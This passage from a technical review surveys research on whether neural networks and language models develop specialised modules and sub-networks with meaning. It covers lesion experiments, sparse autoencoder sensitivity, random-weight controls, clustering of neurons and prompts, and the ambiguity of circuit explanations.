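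Dorrell and colleagues confirmed their theory's predictions in nonlinear feedforward and recurrent networks. They also used the theory to explain seemingly conflicting experiments on the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Some of these experiments found neurons that mix spatial and reward information, while others found separate neurons for each.

### Tasks that take turns

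Dobs and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained a convolutional network to recognise both faces and objects. It developed distinct populations of units for the two tasks, most clearly in its last convolutional layer. A follow-up by Miao and Dobs (2025), *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, reports the effect of removing filters from that layer of the network, which had learned 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. Removing the 20 per cent of filters that mattered most for faces reduced face accuracy from 92.5 to 30.5 per cent. Removing the 20 per cent that mattered most for objects reduced object accuracy from 52.3 to 21.2 per cent.

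This fits poorly with the prediction about joint use. Each training image came from either a face dataset or an object dataset, so the network never had to name a person and an object at the same time. Under the inequality, the two tasks could therefore have shared units. They could have separated because they interfered with each other during learning, or simply because they need different visual details.

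Miao and Dobs then retrained the network on both tasks with the face units permanently switched off. Face accuracy recovered fully, even with both groups of units off, so good performance didn't depend on the original division. Removing the object units still harmed object recognition about as much as before, which suggests the network had not simply repurposed them for faces. Miao and Dobs didn't identify which units replaced the face units, so face recognition may now depend on another specialised group or on units spread more widely through the network.

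The input also affects whether training separates functions. In a context-dependent task, the right response to a stimulus depends on the situation, and only one situation applies at a time. In simulations by Johnston and Fusi (2026), *When and why modular representations emerge*, specialised groups of units emerged for such tasks only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that it varied in only a few independent ways. Tasks that never apply at the same time can therefore end up in separate groups or mixed together, depending on how the input represents them.

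### Two halves that have to cooperate

Béna and Goodman studied the opposite case. Their network has to use both digits of every input, so it always does the two recognition jobs together. Yet two of their measures began to rise only when the two halves were joined by fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. Their third measure, based on learned weight masks, rose substantially below about 1,100.

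Constant joint use was therefore not enough to keep each job in its own half. It may still have kept the jobs in separate directions across both halves, but these measures would miss that. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they could have overlooked specialised structures that don't follow the division they imposed.

They then varied the task and the design, starting from halves of only 25 units. Increasing how often the two digits were equal prevented specialisation, because recognising one digit then gives a lot of information about the other. Using a different set of letters for each half strengthened specialisation, as did giving each half its own input. When both halves received both digits, they specialised only if each had too few units to recognise both digits on its own.

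A shortage of units thus led to specialisation here, while in the toy models of superposition it leads to sharing. These results are compatible because large halves have enough units to do the same work twice, and shrinking them removes the duplicates first. The network has to superpose functions only when it has too few units for a single copy of each.

Measured specialisation also depended on how the halves produced their answer. When they competed to give it, one half often became the main decision-maker and learned both digits, which counted as less specialisation. Deciding and supplying context are arguably separate functions too, but the measures didn't cover them.

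Specialisation could change while the network processed an input. When the halves had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they communicated. When only one digit had appeared, both halves started to specialise in that digit. A list that gives each unit one fixed function can't describe this behaviour.

### Do language models show that energy costs are unnecessary?

Han and colleagues conclude from their experiments on language models that energy costs are not necessary for functional specialisation, including in brains. The models have modules that resemble those of the brain, even though their training loss does not penalise the number of active neurons.

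If language models do have such modules, then specialisation does not require pressure to save energy, because one system that specialises without it is a counterexample. This conclusion is modest, and Han and colleagues leave open how much that pressure shaped the human cortex.

Brains and language models may specialise for different reasons. The domains in a language model use different neurons within the same layers, while specialised neurons in the cortex often lie together in regions. A language model can't explain this clustering because its neurons have no distances between them. The separation that Han and colleagues measured also faded as they counted more neurons for each task, so it may be a weaker kind of specialisation than the brain's.

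Even without energy constraints, task performance is not the only influence on how a network arranges its functions. The activation function, weight decay and layer width could all affect it. Noise can also make strong activity a disadvantage, even in a network with no metabolism. The variance of Poisson noise equals the average signal, so stronger activity is noisier. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) reports that modules arise from a penalty inspired by this kind of noise.

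Han and colleagues go further and suggest that the pressure to avoid interference may be enough by itself to separate functions. Their experiments don't test this, since they never varied how much the domains interfered. The detective novel is a good illustration, but computer code rarely requires reasoning about people's feelings. Under the inequality, coding and reasoning about feelings could therefore share neurons, yet the models mostly keep them apart. Perhaps large models have enough neurons to make sharing unnecessary, or interference during learning matters more than interference during use. Training otherwise identical models on texts that combine the domains and on texts that keep them apart would help explain the separation.

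### Modules without a task

*Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients* (Khona, Chandra and Fiete, 2025) describes a way that modules can form without a task. The gradients in the title are gradual changes in the properties of cells along a brain region, not the gradients used in training. The paper models grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Grid cells form groups, and the spacing jumps from one group to the next, although many properties of the cells change smoothly.

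In the model, neurons on a sheet interact with their neighbours, mostly by inhibiting them, which produces a repeating pattern of activity. When Khona and colleagues made the interaction gradually wider along the sheet, the spacing of the pattern also grew gradually, without forming groups. When they added a second interaction, slightly wider and with the same width everywhere, the spacing changed in sudden steps.

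The steps appear because the fastest-growing pattern dominates at each place. For example, the fixed interaction might favour spacings of 15, 20 and 30, while the graded one favours a single spacing that rises smoothly from 15 to 30. The two effects add up, so the strongest spacing stays near 15 at first, then switches to 20 and later to 30. Khona and colleagues call this peak selection. It predicts that neighbouring groups have spacings in ratios close to those of adjacent whole numbers, such as 4/3 and 3/2 here, and it fits the measured ratios better than earlier models.

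The connections change just as smoothly across a boundary as inside a group, so a search for clusters of strong weights would find no gap in the wiring. But when Khona and colleagues fed the same movement signal to the whole sheet, the patterns on either side of a boundary shifted independently.

This mechanism can't explain specialisation in an ordinary language model, because its units have no neighbours and no position along a gradient. It doesn't add capacity either, since a sheet with several groups needs about as many neurons as separate networks with one group each would need in total.

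### Skills without boundaries

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks on two families of parity problems. Each family had three simple problems, each on three bits, and one problem that combined them. The resulting networks were densely connected, with no obvious structure.

The researchers tried to keep the first combined skill and remove the second. They removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first skill, then briefly retrained the network on that skill alone. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could while preserving the first skill, they could often recover part of the second with a little training. The result depended heavily on the random starting point, and in some networks the skills were separate enough for the removal to work.

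Training never combined the two families, so the overlap fits the prediction for functions that are rarely active together. But Michaud and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a circuit can form in any neurons unless something in training favors particular ones. The large differences between runs point towards this explanation. Adding training problems that combine both families would be a direct test, because using the skills together should then separate them.

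One way to encourage a network to use fewer neurons is to add a penalty called group lasso. It takes the square root of each neuron's total squared weights and adds up the results. Two neurons with totals of 9 and 16 have a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while two with totals of 25 and 0 have a penalty of 5. Ordinary weight decay adds up the totals directly, which gives 25 in both cases, so it doesn't favour using fewer neurons.

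After further training with this penalty, the connections became sparse, and removing neurons now reliably eliminated the second skill. But this training used only problems for the first skill, so it did nothing to preserve the second. The experiment doesn't show that the penalty would give the skills separate neurons in a network that had to keep both.

### Duplicated and entangled functions

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that conventional training often produces what they call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network has several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, such as separate ways to add numbers in different contexts. "Entangled" means that functions that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage.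 Ideally, a network would have one mechanism for each function and keep independent functions separate.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network receives a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can display each hidden neuron's activity as a picture in the same way, and so see the whole computation. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another to draw exactly the same skull.

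The evolved and trained networks produced matching outputs, but their hidden neurons looked completely different. The evolved network came close to the ideal, while the trained one was disorganised. Gradually changing individual weights also varied a picture's underlying concepts much better in networks closer to the ideal.

The comparison shows that identical behaviour can come from very different internal organisation, but not that gradient descent caused the disorder, because the networks differed in more than how their weights were adjusted. The evolved network was built up from smaller ones, with an activation function selected for each neuron and no fixed target. The trained network had a fixed design and one picture to reproduce. Kumar and colleagues expect similar disorder from other methods that optimise a single fixed objective, and think that other uses of gradient descent might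 avoid it. They present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

The networks that learned addition twice in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* are a clear case of fracture. But the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues reused the same steps across tasks. One difference is that the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, while the recurrent networks received all their tasks through the same channels, which made a shared mechanism easier to learn.

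Fracture wastes units, and entanglement causes interference without necessarily letting the network store more. If both are common in large models, some of the overlap between their sub-networks may be disorder rather than reuse or superposition, left in place because training put no pressure on the model to remove it.

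## Whether the sub-networks carry meaning

Nencka and colleagues took the overlap between medical imaging and pathology as a hint of shared semantic representations, but shared vocabulary could also explain it.

A sub-network that represents medical imaging should respond to the subject even when the wording changes, and the model should use it to deal with that subject. Vocabulary and format should not be enough to explain its activity. Other methods and other training runs should also find it. The Galactica study provides only some of this evidence:

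| Test | Possible experiment | Evidence from Galactica |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Describe scans without the usual terms | New prompts from the same lists activated over 70% of the template |
| Use | Switch the sub-network off | None |
| Vocabulary and format | Use the same terms in texts on other subjects | None |
| Agreement | Repeat with another method and a newly trained model | Five runs of one method on one model |

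The 70 per cent is based on averages over a whole experiment, so an active output could still have ignored several of the prompts.

GPT-4 was asked for prompts about "contrast, acquisition, and reconstruction" of medical images, and these words could be used to test whether a sub-network responds to the subject or to the vocabulary. Sentences about a company's acquisition of a rival or the reconstruction of a bombed city each use one of the words but have nothing to do with medicine. "The doctors took a picture of her lungs through her skin" is about medical imaging and uses none of them. A sub-network for the subject should respond to the sentence about lungs and not to the other two.

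The sub-network could still be one for medicine in general. GPT-4 had to avoid all five subjects when it wrote the "off" prompts, so no experiment compared imaging directly with pathology. Outputs that respond to any medical text would pass in both experiments and could account for much of the overlap. An experiment that alternated imaging and pathology prompts would exclude those outputs.

Researchers could test whether a model uses these sub-networks by switching off the outputs that medical imaging does not share with pathology, then comparing how much performance drops on questions about each subject. The best questions would have ordinary words as answers, such as "metal" for what patients must remove before an MRI scan. If the answers were imaging terms like "scan", a drop might only show that the outputs make those words more likely.

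If switching off a sub-network changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because a model can have several routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. The model may normally use two routes but need only one, so switching off the other may not change its answer.

### Features that miss similar texts

Researchers usually decide what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most, but this doesn't show whether the feature misses similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

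They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that an automatic score rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 per cent of 62 new passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals. The judges gave the same rating to 83 per cent of genuine examples, so bad imitations don't explain most of the failures.

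Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 out of 1,347 is only 6 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because they excluded 79 per cent of the features they sampled, either because the features were too rare or because they often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause of poor sensitivity is absorption, in which a feature for mathematics stays off when a narrower feature for algebra is active. Similarly, a feature for medical imaging might respond to most scans but not to ultrasound, because ultrasound has its own feature.

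The test could work for Galactica with little change. GPT-4 would write new imaging prompts that avoid the most common words in the old ones, and the score would be the share of single prompts that activate most of the template. The size of any fall in the score would show how much of the response depended on those words.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In a 2009 study, Bennett and colleagues showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Some voxels seemed to respond when the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. According to *Go Figure*, many readers misunderstood the lesson, partly because the study's only figure showed the uncorrected results.

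Nencka and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so they avoided this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recreates the problem in a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some patterns in its activations seem to track whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews is positive or negative, but correcting for the number of tests removes this result. In harder cases, an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a network that has learned nothing. For example, simple classifiers can recover information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, the vectors that represent a text. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help here, because the information comes from the text, not from training.

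*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and random networks on a larger scale. The team trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature from texts that activated it. To score each description, the same model used it to judge whether the words highlighted in new examples had activated the feature.

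Scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, but random weights scored lower in the smallest. Scores fell to nearly chance level only in a control where a word received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that random networks score well because they normally give a word such as "tumour" the same starting vector each time. A feature can then respond reliably to that word, which makes the feature easy to describe.

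Trained models had richer features than random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In random models, features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score for readable descriptions is not evidence that autoencoders have learned anything from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

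The outputs of an untrained Galactica would probably also distinguish imaging prompts from miscellaneous ones. For a fair comparison, both models would have to read the same text, because the untrained one would continue the prompts with random tokens. The trained model should then do much better on sentences that describe a scan without the usual terms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such comparisons take little compute. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1/21 chance, just under 5 per cent, of beating all 20 random ones. Randomising the weights of only one block would show whether the effect depends on what that block has learned.

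### Sorting neurons and prompts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for modules without deciding in advance which subjects the modules would cover. They gave 7,000 prompts to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each MLP neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over the tokens of each prompt, then expressed the result in standard deviations from the neuron's mean.

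Their algorithm sorts the neurons and the prompts at the same time. Each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of prompts, and every neuron and every prompt belongs to exactly one module. The algorithm tries to maximise

L = ξ × B

Here ξ is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt from the same module. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts, and B is the harmonic mean of these sizes, so small modules lower it sharply.

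B keeps one module from containing nearly all the neurons and prompts. Suppose there are six neurons and six prompts. If two modules have three of each, both have size 9, and B is 9. If one module has five of each and the other has one of each, the sizes are 25 and 1, and B is 1.9. The uneven division would score higher only if its average activation were almost five times as high.

The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. It then does the same for each prompt and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

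To name a module, Yu and colleagues selected the prompts on which its neurons were most active and asked a language model what the prompts had in common. In an example with five modules, the answers were instructions to adopt a persona or task, short direct queries, texts in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. Only some of these are topics, while others, such as a prompt's language or length, are real properties of the input but not what the term "semantic representation" suggests.

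The labels can also mislead. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons for information retrieval and direct queries are concentrated in layers 1 and 2. Yu and colleagues conclude that this function needs little processing, but prompt length could be a simpler explanation. A neuron that is unusually active at the start of any text will have a high average on short prompts, because they have few later tokens to bring the average down.

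Yu and colleagues did not test the labels causally, for example by switching off the writing module to see whether the model wrote worse but still programmed normally. They also didn't check whether a label could predict which new prompts would activate its module. A language model asked what a group of prompts has in common will probably produce an answer for any group, so random groups would be a useful control.

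### From ten modules to twenty

The researcher chooses the number of modules, K. With 10 modules, the 3-billion-parameter model had one for algorithmic programming and one for writing. With 20, programming split into narrower modules, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and systems. Writing also split, into creative, formal and professional writing.

Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model. But large modules will tend to split anyway when the researcher asks for more modules, because the algorithm has to return the number requested and B favours modules of similar size. If the hierarchy is real, the neurons in the three narrower writing modules should come mostly from the original writing module. Similar labels are weaker evidence than shared neurons, because a language model could give similar labels to quite different sets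 of neurons.

They also tested whether the modules contain information about the type of prompt. The prompts came from seven categories, such as mathematics, translation and ethics. A simple classifier received only the average activity of each module and had to name the category of 1,400 new prompts. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with modules from a standard clustering method, k-means, for comparison:

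| Modules | ξ | Accuracy | Accuracy with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 60% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 75% | 71% |
| 15 | 0.87 | 82% | 79% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 82% | 79% |

Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time, so the modules carry a lot of information about the category. Part of the improvement from 5 to 15 modules may come simply from giving the classifier more numbers. Going from 15 to 20 made no difference, although ξ continued to rise, so a higher ξ doesn't guarantee that the modules carry more information about these categories.

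The test doesn't separate meaning from vocabulary or format. Computer code, equations and Chinese text look so different that a program counting characters could probably tell many of the prompts apart. The modules are also "decoupled" by construction, because the algorithm doesn't let a neuron belong to more than one. The study is evidence that groups of neurons correspond to broad types of prompt, but it can't show whether those groups would overlap if the algorithm allowed it.

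### Communities that don't match cognitive categories

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) started from human categories and found a poor match in Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. Their "modules" are architectural parts, such as the matrix that computes the queries in one attention layer.

ChatGPT 3.5 listed the cognitive skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. Bhandari and colleagues then pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded what share of each part's weights survived. A skill's link to a part is

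link = Σ (questions that need the skill) × (importance of the part)

added up over the datasets. The importance of a part is its share of surviving weights, reduced if pruning changed the model's accuracy on that dataset.

Bhandari and colleagues used a standard algorithm to group skills with similar links into communities. These communities did not match the categories psychologists use, such as memory, executive function and social cognition. However, when they grouped the parts instead, each community had a distinct mix of skills.

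The mismatch is weak evidence about the model because the skills depend on the datasets. If the same questions need both planning and problem-solving, the formula gives the two skills identical links to every part, even if the model handles them in different places. The parts are also very coarse, because each is a whole matrix and contributes to almost everything, just as every circuit Hanna and colleagues found included every MLP layer. Han and colleagues compared individual neurons instead and found groups of tasks that matched their four domains fairly well.

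Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on sets of skills, changing only the parts in the matching community. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equally large random selection of parts, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all the parts worked best. These results don't rule out that a community handles its matching skills, because fine-tuning tests where a model can learn something new, which need not be where it handles the skills it already has.

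### Experts with known boundaries

In a mixture-of-experts model, the architecture sets the boundaries of the sub-networks. Each expert layer contains several separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends every token to only a few of them. The other experts contribute nothing at that position. These models are a hard case for the claim that sub-networks carry meaning, because an expert can have an exact boundary and still have no recognisable subject.

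An expert might specialise in a topic, particular tokens or a grammatical role, and comparing where the router sends the word "contrast" in different texts could help tell these apart. If "contrast" goes to the same expert in a radiology report, a camera manual and an essay on two novels, that expert probably responds to the token. An expert for radiology would receive many different words from the report, including "the", but few from the other texts. An expert for nouns would receive "contrast" and "camera" but not "the", whatever the text.

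A comparison with random weights is necessary here too. Each word has its own input vector, so even an untrained router will tend to send the same word to the same expert. Specialisation by token could therefore be partly left over from the starting weights. Designers also often train routers to spread tokens evenly across experts, so an expert may receive unrelated tokens just to balance the load.

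### Different dictionaries, different features

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, just as they choose the number of modules, and the size changes which features appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes like those of the four-unit network. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. Training rewards having few active features, which favours the nine combinations even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

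To see whether this happens in a language model, they took a dictionary of 49,152 directions from GPT-2 Small and trained a second autoencoder on the directions themselves. It learned to rebuild each one from about four of 2,304 simpler directions. The direction for Albert Einstein combined simpler ones, including those for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. So even a feature with a clear meaning can be partly about spelling.

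The simpler directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the larger set, so the breakdown is incomplete. Larger dictionaries also add information. When Leask and colleagues doubled a dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one.

One dictionary might have a feature for chest X-rays, while another describes the same text with one feature for medicine and one for pictures. Both could be accurate, so if a dictionary has no feature for chest X-rays, that is not strong evidence that the model lacks the concept.

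Results with artificial data support the same conclusion. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common, although they explained 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Medical imaging is rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary could easily miss features for it.

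Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, while keeping some parts at or near random starting values. They froze the features' directions in one version and the weights that determine when each feature is active in another. In a third, they let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting directions at 0.8 or more. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, and normal autoencoders scored 0.72.

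These autoencoders were only partly random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that can change freely during training, and the versions with one frozen part could learn the other. But their scores show that readable descriptions and successful edits do not prove that a dictionary has found the model's own features. An edit to a medical-imaging feature might work because the feature's direction partly overlaps several directions the model actually uses.

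### Many explanations for one behaviour

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that could each perform this task perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR.

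A single neuron's activity can exactly match two different logical functions. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If every value above 0 counts as "true", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 counts as "true", it computes AND.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the method. The neuron in the example counts the inputs, and the readings conflict only because each has to reduce that count to true or false. Each connection that a circuit can keep or drop without effect also doubles the number of circuits.

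A stricter test didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues proposed two algorithms, then replaced internal values in the network and checked whether the output changed as it would under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

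Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, which might reduce the number further, but nobody can list all its circuits to check. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone doesn't seem to remove the ambiguity.

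In medical imaging, researchers who find a circuit that produces the right answers should therefore also look for a different circuit that does equally well, and for an input or intervention on which the two disagree.

### Modules without names

A module can be real even if no human word describes it. In the network that recognised athletes' names, removing the neurons that add up the scores of first names and surnames would damage a specific ability, but a score of +1 for "Babe" doesn't correspond to any concept people use.

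A module can be useful even when its meaning is unknown. Liu and colleagues could tell that one model was derived from another by comparing functional networks whose jobs they didn't know. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier that used the activity of their modules but not the modules' labels. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task, and Méloux and colleagues say that several incompatible explanations may be tolerable if the aim is only to predict or control a model.

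This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a module because it doesn't match a category from psychology. It supports the claim that networks have functional parts, but not that those parts represent subjects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that a method can do well on a practical benchmark without having found anything specific to the trained network, so researchers need to compare it with a suitable alternative before concluding that it has.

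A sub-network's name matters most when people rely on it. Nencka and colleagues hope to use sub-networks to steer models away from unwanted behaviour and to judge an answer before it is complete. A monitor built on a sub-network could work without anyone knowing what the sub-network represents, as long as its developers had measured how often it fails. But if they call a feature "harmful requests" because the examples they read were all harmful, they may assume that it responds to every harmful request. The feature could miss many requests that a person would consider equally harmful, and Tian and colleagues use this case to explain why sensitivity matters.
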